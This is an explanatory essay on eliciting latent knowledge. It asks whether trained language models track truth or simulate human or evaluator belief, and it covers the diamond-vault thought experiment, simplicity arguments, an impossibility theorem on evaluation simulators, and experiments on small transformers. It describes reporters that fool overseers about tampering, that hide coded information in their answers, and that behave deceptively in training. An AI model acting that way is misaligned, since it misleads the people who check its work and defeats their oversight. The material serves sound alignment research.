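# Evidence on whether language models learn to track truth or to track human belief

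## Two things a language model could learn from human answers

A language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by imitating text that people wrote. Developers then adjust it with further examples and ratings, many of which also come from people. A model trained this way could learn to answer questions with its best estimate of what is true, or with its best prediction of what people would say. The two answers match on most questions, so it is hard to tell from ordinary questions which one the model has learned to give. They differ where people are wrong, and the difference would matter most for a model that knows more than the people who check its work.

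Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests public knowledge of global statistics, asks whether around 25, 60 or 85 percent of the world's one-year-olds received a vaccine against some disease in 2024. The right answer is 85. According to Gapminder's *Survey Results*, 73 percent of the people it tested chose a lower figure, and in Japan 92 percent did. A *truth-tracker*, meaning a model whose answers follow its best estimate of what is true, picks 85 percent. A *human-belief simulator*, meaning a model whose answers follow its prediction of what people, or its evaluators, would say or accept, picks one of the lower figures. Which one depends on whose answers it predicts, because the most common wrong answer in Japan differs from the most common one overall. A *divergence case* is a question like this, on which the truth and the relevant human belief differ.

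These errors have a pattern. Gapminder (2017) asked the public in fourteen rich countries twelve factual questions, each with three options. People who simply lacked the facts and guessed at random would get about four right, but the average was 2.2. Something therefore leads people to particular wrong answers, and a network can learn that kind of regularity.

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes. A model that tracks truth but has bad information is honest even though it says false things.

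### How developers train a model and look inside it

*Pretraining* adjusts a network's internal numbers, called *weights*, so that it gives more probability to each next word in a very large body of text. Gradient descent lowers the *loss*, the measure of the network's error, in small steps. The result is a *base model*, which continues text, whether from a textbook or a forum argument.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of example answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce answers this second model rates highly. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) instead uses a program to check answers, for instance by running the code a model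 wrote or comparing its final number with a known solution. A human rater can reward a persuasive mistake, but a sound checking program can't reward a mistake in the part of the answer it checks.

Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe for truth has an AUROC of 0.9, it scores the true sentence higher in nine out of ten random pairs of one true and one false sentence.

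### The diamond and the tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its best-known form with a story about an AI that operates a vault full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it in place. Yet the predictor could hardly have computed that video correctly without representing, somewhere in its computation, that someone would tamper with the camera.

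To extract that information, the developers attach a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy scenes, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can be confident about what happened. At least two different reporters would do well in this training.

The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of the room and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among them and answers that it is in the robber's pack. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video alone, and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on the easy scenes. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers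 that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. A system that chose its actions by the human simulator's answers would again favour tampering that fools people.

Both reporters have the same loss on the easy scenes, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces the honest one. The human simulator need not have any motive to look good to people, as *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out, although its name misleads some readers into looking for one. It computes its own answer, roughly as a person would reason, whereas the direct translator looks up what the predictor has already computed. The human simulator therefore fails on hard questions partly from lack of ability, because training on questions that people can answer gives it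 no way to answer the others.

### One world model, two output maps

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, reduced it to a few lines of pseudocode in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In compact form, with *x* for the input and *q* for the question:

- M⁺(x, q) = f⁺(q, deduction(world_model(x)))
- M⁻(x, q) = f⁻(q, deduction(world_model(x)))

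In this version, the truth-tracker M⁺ and the human-belief simulator M⁻ build the same world model and derive the same conclusions from it, and they differ only in the last step. M⁺ uses the map f⁺, which translates the question into a statement in the model's internal language, finds what the deduction concluded about it, and puts the result into words. M⁻ uses the map f⁻, which searches the conclusions for one about what a human would answer to this question and copies out that answer. f⁻ can treat the question as just a string of characters. For the vaccination question, the shared world model contains the facts that about 85 percent of the children got a vaccine and that most people would give a lower figure. M⁺ outputs the 85 percent figure, and M⁻ outputs the lower one.

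### Which solution is simpler?

If both maps fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the biases of the training process. The usual conjecture is that training has a *simplicity prior*, a tendency to find the solution with the shorter description. People have used this conjecture to argue both that models will learn to track truth and that they will learn to track human belief.

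A language model might learn to track truth because a network that predicts the world needs a model of the world, and reading answers off that model should be easy. Christiano and colleagues argue that a direct translator, which reports what is in the predictor's model, has to specify how each human concept appears there. A human simulator, which answers as a person would, has to specify the concepts, the relations among them and a procedure for drawing human conclusions, including mistaken ones. Modelling human error doesn't improve its answers to questions that people get right. Many people share the intuition that models will learn to report the truth. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano recalls years of conversations with machine-learning researchers and judges that a large fraction of the optimists expected some strategy to make capable models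 generalize towards honest reporting.

Christiano had also made the opposite case, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A good enough world model represents people, including those who write the training answers. To predict their answers, a network needs only a pointer to that part of the model. To answer honestly, it needs rules for putting the model's contents into natural language, and these rules are longer because the meanings of words contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed. Christiano supposes that the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest output 10,000 and the human-predicting output 1,000. Under a prior that halves a solution's probability with every extra bit, the honest model is 2^9000 times less probable, even though the 9,000-bit difference is tiny compared with the size of the world model.

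Those figures are invented, and the gap may not exist. A world model that includes people already includes how they use words, and the honest map f⁺ could reuse that knowledge. Hubinger therefore compares K(f⁺ | world model) with K(f⁻ | world model), where K is the number of bits needed to specify a map once the world model is in place. Belief has the advantage only if the first is larger. Hubinger finds it very plausible that reuse closes the gap, though that would only make the two maps equally simple. He describes two ways it could fail. The world model might represent people as masses of neurons, from which the meaning of a word is hard to read off. Or it might contain an easily reused model of people reasoning in language, mistakes included. The simplest way to reuse that model is to copy the mistakes too, which makes f⁺ behave just like f⁻.

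Pretraining pushes a language model towards modelling people, since people wrote the text, and *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) treats predicting human words as a way of learning to simulate humans. But the resulting model of people has gaps. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave six models profiles of 391 British participants and had them predict how each person's stance on three topics would change after reading Reddit comments. All six predicted too many neutral stances and changes of view that were too frequent and too small, and they failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. This is evidence against faithful simulation of individuals, but a human-belief simulator only needs to predict the answer a typical annotator would give to a factual question.

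The strongest reason to expect a model to learn human belief is that, as its model of the world expands, translating its concepts into human ones can become harder than simulating a person. Simulation gets no harder, because the person's own model of the world stays the same size, but translation gets harder as the AI's concepts move further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room, attached to a predictor that works with rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each new layer lengthens the translation, with no obvious upper bound, until simulating a human is easier. They admit that the example is unrealistic, and they think language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case the translation could stay short. Favoring fast computation over short descriptions also makes a model more likely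 to learn to report the truth, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. That advantage can vanish if the human reasoning needed in training is easy to reproduce.

So far the human answers have all been correct. Once they contain errors, the amount of data starts to matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data. Up to a constant, the cost of a solution *p* is

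cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its misfit to the labels costs. The learner pays L once and D again with every example. With little data the simple solution wins, and with enough data the better-fitting one does, however complex it is. In their experiments on images of coloured handwritten digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the formula predicts.

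To apply this to human labels, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the truth-tracker is 1,000 bits shorter than the human-belief simulator, but the annotators' mistakes add 0.01 bits per example to its loss. Its advantage is gone after 100,000 examples. This happens only if the mistakes are regular, because neither solution can predict random slips, which add equally to the loss of both. With flawless labels, D is zero for both, so the simpler solution is favored at any amount of data.

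### What "simplicity" means, and how it could act

Much of this argument leaves "simple" undefined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *Simplicity arguments*, as part of a related debate about whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training. He notes that "simple" can refer to the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python, which depends on the language chosen. It can also refer to the number of parameters, roughly the weights, that the network uses for the algorithm. Sometimes it means only "more probable beforehand", in which case the claim that training favours simple solutions is true by definition and predicts nothing.

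Carlsmith also suspects that the differences are small. His calculation concerns a model's goals, but it applies here too. If a trillion-parameter network uses one percent of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the whole. If the network needs the concept anyway, the only added complexity comes from pointing to it, and labeling 2^50 different concepts takes at most 50 bits each. By this estimate, a network that already represents both what is true and what people say about it saves little by pointing to one rather than the other. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's figure of 9,000 bits, and nobody has measured the real one.

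Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could influence training. A simpler solution could help a model earn reward by freeing parameters for other tasks. Or training could favor the simpler of two solutions even when both earn equal reward. If only the first effect exists, the shorter map would have little advantage in a network with spare capacity.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks favour simple functions among those that fit their training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained small networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs, showing them 64 of the 128 possible cases. That leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly. Before training, networks with random weights were exponentially more likely to express simple functions than complex ones, and when the researchers weakened this bias,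 the trained networks did much worse on simple targets. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may have an extreme form of the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which researchers used it to construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn. However, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists research that points to a lack of such a bias alongside the studies that evaluate it. A function of seven bits is also much simpler than a world model, and none of these experiments tests whether networks learn to track truth or human belief.

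### A model with many viewpoints

A language model may hold many viewpoints and use the context to select one, whereas both candidates assume that it always answers from the same standpoint. Pretraining text comes from doctors, novelists, flat-earthers and people whose knowledge was current in 1950, and a network that predicts the next word does better if it can tell which of them is writing.

Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, had to say what share of the world's waste comes from North America. In a prompt about a museum poster, it picked around 42 percent. When the prompt asked it to explain its conclusion in three steps, it picked the correct figure, around 14 percent. Both prompts asked for the correct answer. The reasoning steps may themselves have helped, so the case shows that the answer depended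 on context but doesn't establish that the model switched viewpoints. A *persona* is a character whose speech a model produces and who has beliefs of its own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) asks whether the model shares those beliefs.

The three possibilities lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers can run.

| Experiment | Truth-tracker | Human-belief simulator | Viewpoint set by context |
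|---|---|---|---|
| A network learns from a mixture of right and wrong answers | It favours the right answers, even when they are not the majority | It reproduces the answers that people give most often | It follows whichever source the prompt resembles |
| Larger models face popular misconceptions | Errors fall as knowledge grows | Errors persist or rise as the model predicts people better | Errors depend on the wording and setting of the question |
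| A probe looks for truth in the activations | Its reading matches the model's answers | Its reading and the answers part in divergence cases | Its reading may shift with the speaker |
| Developers fine-tune on systematically wrong labels | The model tends to return to the truth on new questions | It learns the labellers' error and extends it | It adopts a character who errs that way, and may drop it elsewhere |
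| A user states a false belief | The answer stays put | The answer moves towards the user's belief | The answer moves if the conversation suggests such a speaker |
| A program replaces the human rater | Answers change mainly where ability improves | Answers move towards whatever the program accepts | Answers improve in settings that resemble the training tasks |

A real model could mix these patterns, tracking the truth in arithmetic and human opinion in politics. The row on probes also needs care, because finding truth in a model's activations is not by itself evidence against the human-belief simulator. Hubinger's M⁻ computes the truth as a step toward producing the human answer. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, would also represent a great deal of truth. Carlsmith observes that it would need accurate concepts of honesty and of its developers'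 intended goal in order to behave as they wanted. A probe that finds truth therefore doesn't show that a model is honest. A more informative test would compare what the model represents with what it outputs, on questions where a different answer would bring some advantage.

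## Why most training data cannot tell the two apart

A training example can favour the truth-tracker or the human-belief simulator only if the two would answer it differently, and on most examples they don't. For example, both name Paris as the capital of France, which matches the label, so gradient descent has no error to correct in either model.

Divergence cases can separate them, but the direction depends on where the label came from. If a random member of the public labels Gapminder's vaccination question, the label is probably too low and the simulator fits it better. If the label comes from health statistics, it is 85 percent and the tracker fits it better. Training examples therefore come in three kinds:

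- *Shared answers*: people are right, and both solutions fit.
- *Copied errors*: people are wrong and the label repeats their mistake, which favours the simulator.
- *Checked answers*: people would be wrong, but someone established the label independently of what people believe, which favours the tracker.

A label's category depends on whose beliefs the simulator predicts. A radiologist's reading of a difficult scan is a checked answer if the simulator predicts what laypeople believe. If it predicts what radiologists believe, the same reading is a shared answer, or a copied error when the whole profession is mistaken.

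### Where real data falls

| Data | What fixes the label | What it mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Whatever the writer wrote | Shared answers, with many copied errors and some corrections of them |
| Human ratings | A rater's preference | Shared answers where raters can judge, copied errors where a mistake convinces them |
| Expert labels | A specialist's judgement | Shared answers, checked answers on lay misconceptions, copied errors where specialists share a mistake |
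| Formal proofs | A proof-checking program | Shared and checked answers |
| Program tests | The result of running the code | Shared and checked answers, for the cases the tests cover |
| Resolved forecasts | What later happened | Shared and checked answers, after a wait |

EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on getting models to reveal what they know, worries about the first two rows. Models often reproduce the misconceptions in human writing, and a powerful model trained to please raters may learn to tell plausible stories that people can't distinguish from the truth. But web text also contains corrections of these misconceptions, which makes it hard to classify. An encyclopaedia article about a common misconception gives both the error and the right answer, and predicting the page well requires both.

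Scoring a model on resolved forecasts, which look like the cleanest source of checked answers, doesn't solve the problem. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds. But Friedl and colleagues explain that such a rule can be applied only when the true outcome is known, and that it rewards honesty only on the forecasts it scores. A deployed model has to answer honestly even when nobody will ever score the answer.

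Even when training answers have been checked, a model that simulates a better-informed person may fit them as well as one that tracks the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the diamond vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software holes that a person could think of. An onlooker who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the onlooker gives the wrong answer. A reporter that searches human knowledge more thoroughly and checks all hundred holes gives the right answer. It fails only when an AI uses some property of transistors that no human understands, and the operator could never have put that case into the training data.

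Better labels therefore rule out that a model is simulating a careless person, but it could still be simulating a careful one. Mechanical checks have a similar weakness, since a model trained on the results of program tests could learn either which programs are correct or which ones pass the tests. Friedl and colleagues call a model an *evaluation simulator* if it reproduces the verdict of whatever checks its answers, human or not.

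### What a wrong label costs

Even a small share of copied errors can determine whether a model learns to track truth or human belief. The description-length formula from the previous section counts a solution's own length once and adds its misfit to the labels on every example. For yes/no labels, this misfit is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the *N* labels repeats human errors, and that the tracker treats these errors as noise. It then does best to give the true answer a probability of 1 − e. Each correct label costs it log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits and each wrong one costs log₂(1/e) bits. The average is the *binary entropy* of the error rate:

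H(e) = −e · log₂(e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

A simulator that predicts every error pays none of this, so the tracker's extra cost is N · H(e).

If 3 percent of a million labels are wrong, a model that tracks truth has a loss of about 0.044 bits on each of the 970,000 correct labels and 5.06 bits on each of the 30,000 wrong ones, for a total of about 194,000 bits. If 0.01 percent are wrong, or 100 labels, the total falls to about 1,470 bits. Memorising the wrong labels wouldn't help, because listing them takes roughly the same number of bits.

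The tracker has the lower total cost only if

L(simulator) − L(tracker) > N · H(e)

where L is the length of each solution. In words, describing human error has to cost more than 194,000 bits in the first case and more than 1,470 in the second. If it cost 10,000 bits, to pick a number, the simulator would win on the sloppy labels and the tracker on the careful ones, with the balance tipping at about 860 errors in the million. Collecting more labels of the same quality helps the simulator. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, the tracker's extra cost reaches 194,000 bits after about 132 million labels.

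The comparison leaves out a hybrid of the two that may be more realistic than either. Suppose ten popular misconceptions account for 20,000 of the 30,000 wrong labels, and the other 10,000 are random slips that no model can predict. A tracker could add a special rule for each misconception, at perhaps 500 bits a rule. The rules would take 5,000 bits and the slips about 81,000, far less than the 194,000 the tracker needed before. The full simulator also has to encode the slips, so it needs fewer bits than the hybrid only if its whole account of human error takes fewer than 5,000. On an eleventh misconception that never came up in training, the hybrid would give the true answer and the full simulator the popular one.

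### Clean labels leave the choice to the prior

With no errors, N · H(e) is zero. The simulator loses its advantage without the tracker gaining one, so the biases of the training process decide between them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, likens the result to a coin flip. The outcome itself may be close to certain, because with a gap as large as Christiano's invented 9,000 bits, a simplicity prior would pick the shorter solution practically every time. But nobody knows which solution is shorter, so the coin flip is a fair description of what an outsider knows.

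According to *a problem and three ideas*, the honest reporter and the simulator must fit the labels exactly equally well, because any labeling errors would favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think some errors are acceptable if training already favors the honest reporter, and they call this tolerance a margin of error. In the calculation above, the margin is the number of bits by which the tracker is shorter.

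Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to stay within the margin. Developers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary choices of wording don't count as errors. An AI critic could point out how a confident labeller might be mistaken. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the model's behaviour, then recheck or discard them. If 10,000 examples are enough for training, the error rate only needs to be well below one in 10,000. Getting a billion examples without a single mistake would require a rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think even that may be achievable with enough care, and they expect the prior to be the harder problem.

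Researchers can estimate N · H(e) by rechecking a sample of labels, although they will miss the errors they share with the labellers. They have no comparable way to measure the difference in length. No general procedure finds the shortest description of a function, so any known description gives only an upper limit, and subtracting one upper limit from another can give a difference with the wrong sign. Researchers would also need to know how the network stores its concepts, because the relevant lengths are only what each solution adds to the existing world model. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2021 that large language models contained some computations that people could recognise and many that they couldn't, which might have no short explanation. A direct comparison would also need a known tracker and a known simulator, which researchers can't identify without first solving the original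 problem of telling the two apart.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to make exact what it means to fit the training data, an idea the argument so far has used informally. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker has that information.

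A variable is *observable* for a decision-maker who receives its value directly, and *latent* otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in September 1846. An AI can infer more about a latent variable than its developers can, even when both have the same inputs. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser scans, but the drone can extract shapes and distances from them while the operator can't.

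Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers have only these reports, so they can reward a correct answer about the temperature but can't check one about sunshine. The AI may still be able to make a good guess about sunshine from the measurements. Its answer is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under its own model of the world.

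The theorems are about *robustly capable* agents, which choose the answers with the highest expected reward in every situation considered. For the weather AI, these situations might include reports from a hotter country or from a station with a jammed wind gauge.

Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given the AI's information, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. If the engineer overlooks one bug in ten at random, the most probable verdict is still the correct one. If the engineer always approves code that mishandles leap years, a model can learn to approve it too.

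This is stricter than the description-length calculation, which could favor a tracker that made some errors. The theorem does not penalize complexity, because a robustly capable agent by definition collects all the available reward. It resembles the calculation with unlimited data, where N · H(e) outgrows any fixed difference in length.

The impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The engineer labels every training snippet correctly, for instance, but would miss a subtle bug that someone had hidden on purpose. The theorem also assumes that the training procedure is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, meaning that it might output any of them. Under these conditions, it may output the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two rewards:

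- U gives 1 if the answer is the most probable truth, given the agent's information, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ gives 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise.

It then takes four steps.

1. During training, the evaluator's most probable verdict is always the most probable truth. The same answers are therefore best under U and under Ũ.
2. Take an agent that maximises Ũ everywhere, inside and outside training. In the training situations it also maximises U, so its score there is as high as an honest agent's.
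3. The procedure is indifferent between agents with the best possible score, so it may output this one.
4. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. It earns 1 under Ũ and 0 under U.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely training is to produce a simulator. The same proof works for absurd agents, such as a reporter described by Christiano and colleagues that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions, to exclude this reporter. But if no training example comes from 2022, a reward for its behaviour could replace Ũ and the proof would still hold. The theorem is therefore no more evidence that training will produce a simulator than that it will produce the banana reporter. Simulating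 the evaluator is a more serious possibility because it may be a simple rule that works well, but that is an argument about the prior, which the theorem doesn't include.

The theorem applies only to "indifferent" training procedures. Friedl and colleagues define a procedure as indifferent if it might output either agent *for all the developers know*, so the condition depends partly on what the developers know. If someone showed that gradient descent reliably produces trackers rather than simulators, the theorem would remain true but would no longer apply. Nor would it apply to a procedure that inspects the model's internals and rejects simulators, because the theorem's informal version covers only training that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal computations, to provide feedback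 during training. They also call for tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

Developers could also try to widen the training data until there are no situations where the evaluator errs. That would remove one of the theorem's conditions, but Friedl and colleagues doubt people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

Some of the paper's simplifications make its conclusion stronger. The paper assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes the problem of translating between AI and human concepts, which is behind much of the argument that a tracker would be complex. So even an AI with entirely human concepts could learn to simulate its evaluator.

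Friedl and colleagues also show that a capable enough agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers encourages honesty wherever the evaluator knows the truth. This can work even when the agent's information is poor. In their example, a football referee relies on the linesmen, and an infallible video review scores the referee's calls after the match. The referee does best by calling whatever seems most likely, even though some of the calls will be wrong. Training goes wrong only when the review makes mistakes, or when the referee has learned to care about the review and later works under a less accurate one.

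### Two penalties and the reporters that beat them

If perfect scores can't separate the two solutions, developers could add a penalty that depends on how a model reaches its answers. Researchers proposed many such penalties in 2021 and 2022. *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a contest, run by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, that drew 197 proposals. The judges counted a proposal as broken if they could describe one plausible situation in which training would still prefer a bad reporter. Such a counterexample shows that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would.

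One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This could favor the direct translator because, when two cases have identical video but a thief has taken the diamond in only one, its answer changes and the human simulator's does not.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the numbers in the predictor's state to pick one at random, favouring the more likely ones. If the video would leave a person 90 percent sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter answers "safe" about nine times in ten. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the penalty requires, but they carry no information about where the diamond is. This randomised reporter is also much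 simpler and faster than the direct translator wherever the human simulator is.

Other contestants tried to repair the idea by rewarding only useful variation. A second AI would receive the reporter's answers and try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from them. Random-looking answers would earn little reward, because decoding them might take too much computation. But the reporter could hide coded information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Limiting the reporter to short answers and testing them for consistency makes this harder. The Alignment Research Center thought the remaining loophole existed only under a more pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that got this far.

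Another penalty depends on when the predictor computes the information that a reporter uses. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works through events in order and produces the video at the end. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond. The human simulator needs the finished video, because a fake screen that the thief put in front of the camera might rip an hour later, and a person watching would notice. The penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the internal values a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If it left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could read only the earliest values and redo the rest of the predictor's work without increasing its penalty.

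A penalty on computation fails when what people will believe becomes clear before what is true. Suppose a thief first tries to rig the camera undetectably, and will take the diamond only if the rigging works. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still to come. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, the penalty favours it. The reporter then answers that the diamond is safe even when it will be stolen, which is the kind of error the penalty was meant to prevent.

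The penalties still have some value despite both counterexamples, because they force a bad reporter to do more work or confine it to particular kinds of predictor. Christiano and colleagues advise training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A single tracker could then be enough to flag a dangerous plan. If all the reporters are simulators, however, they can all give the same answer and miss the theft.

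## Models trained from scratch on right and wrong answers

Researchers can test whether training favours correct answers by using a corpus where each problem's right and wrong answers appear equally often. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on such data. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each given once with a correct worked solution and once with a false one.

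In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The correct solution simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while a false one might contain a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In the other version, the errors are coherent, meaning that every false solution to a given type of problem uses the same wrong rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. By the description-length argument, a network should favour the truth over random errors but not over a false rule that is just as short.

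Nothing in the text marks a solution as right or wrong, so a network fits the data best by giving half its probability to the correct solution. If it gives more than half, the excess comes from how the network learns rather than from the data.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

The usual measure is *pair accuracy*, the percentage of problems on which the model has a lower loss on the correct solution than on one particular false solution. Suppose a problem has four possible false solutions, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the four errors are equally common. It gives 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 12.5 percent to each false one. The correct solution has the lower loss in every comparison, so pair accuracy is 100 percent, even though the model gives the false solutions together the same probability as the correct one. If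 there were only one possible false solution, the same model would give 50 percent to each solution and the comparison would be a tie.

Krestnikov's alternative adds up every false solution that the error-writing program could have produced for the problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ)]

In the example, the correct solution's share is 50 / (50 + 4 × 12.5), or 50 percent. A model that has memorised which error went with the problem gives 50 percent to each of the two solutions it saw and nothing to the rest, so its share is also 50 percent. A model that copies frequencies therefore scores exactly 50 percent, however many forms the error can take. Krestnikov can compute the share because the program has a finite list of possible errors for each problem, 12 on average in the main corpus.

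### Scattered errors and consistent ones

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the wrong solutions contain random errors, the largest of these models assigns 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct solution. That is 9 points more than it would assign by copying the frequencies in its training data, whereas pair accuracy suggests an advantage of 37 points. The smaller models show no preference for correct solutions when measured by probability, even though their pair accuracy is high.

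The very low shares at small sizes don't mean that those models prefer errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related arithmetic corpus with no false solutions, where the share should be 100 percent. It was 99.7 percent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 percent at 3.5 million, because the smallest model gives a lot of probability to strings that never occurred. This misplaced probability could hide a small preference for truth. On a second mixed corpus, where right and wrong solutions belong to different problems, the largest model's share is 59.4 percent, almost the same as on the first mixed corpus, and the preference already appears at 12 million parameters.

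When the false solutions follow coherent rules, the models show no preference for the truth at any size. The shares fall slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose solutions have equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

Models also favor coherent errors over correct answers when the errors are more common in the training data. When a false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model favored the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of them. The comparisons are fair because the rule produces only one false solution per problem. A model that simulated human belief would also favor the more common answer. Random errors had a different effect.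 When an 86-million-parameter model saw four different errors for every correct solution, it still gave the correct one 36 percent of the probability, whereas copying the training frequencies would have given it 20 percent.

### How the evidence for compression fell apart

Krestnikov argued in the first version of the paper that models favour truth because it compresses better, but the new measure overturned the experiments behind this claim. In one of them, the corpus used several false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Each rule was short, but a model would have to memorise which rule applied where, and this was supposed to favour the truth. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 percent, which looked like strong support, but the share hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The second rule had only split the false probability between two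 solutions, which made it easier for the correct solution to be more probable than each of them.

The other experiment made a single false rule longer. The rule multiplies two numbers correctly, then adds an offset from a stored table, with the first number determining which entry to use. With one entry, the offset is always the same, but with 64 the model has 64 constants to learn. If a longer false rule puts falsehood at a disadvantage, the correct answer should do better as the table grows. At 86 million parameters, its probability relative to the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, but its probability relative to all the answers the table could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. The two measures differ because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads probability over many false answers, leaving little for any single one.

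Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference grows with the length of the false rule, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than its finding. Both experiments still show that a pairwise measure can produce a large effect even when the balance between truth and falsehood stays the same or shifts towards falsehood.

The single-offset rule is an exception to this pattern. It is false but perfectly consistent, and it produces only one false answer, yet models still favored the truth at every size, with shares from 55.6 to 63.0 percent. Krestnikov notes that this rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no measured explanation for the result. Perhaps it matters that this rule adds a step to the true one, whereas the bracket rule replaces the true one with something equally short. The experiments don't test that guess,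 but they do rule out the claim that networks never filter out a consistent falsehood.

### When the model can predict the error

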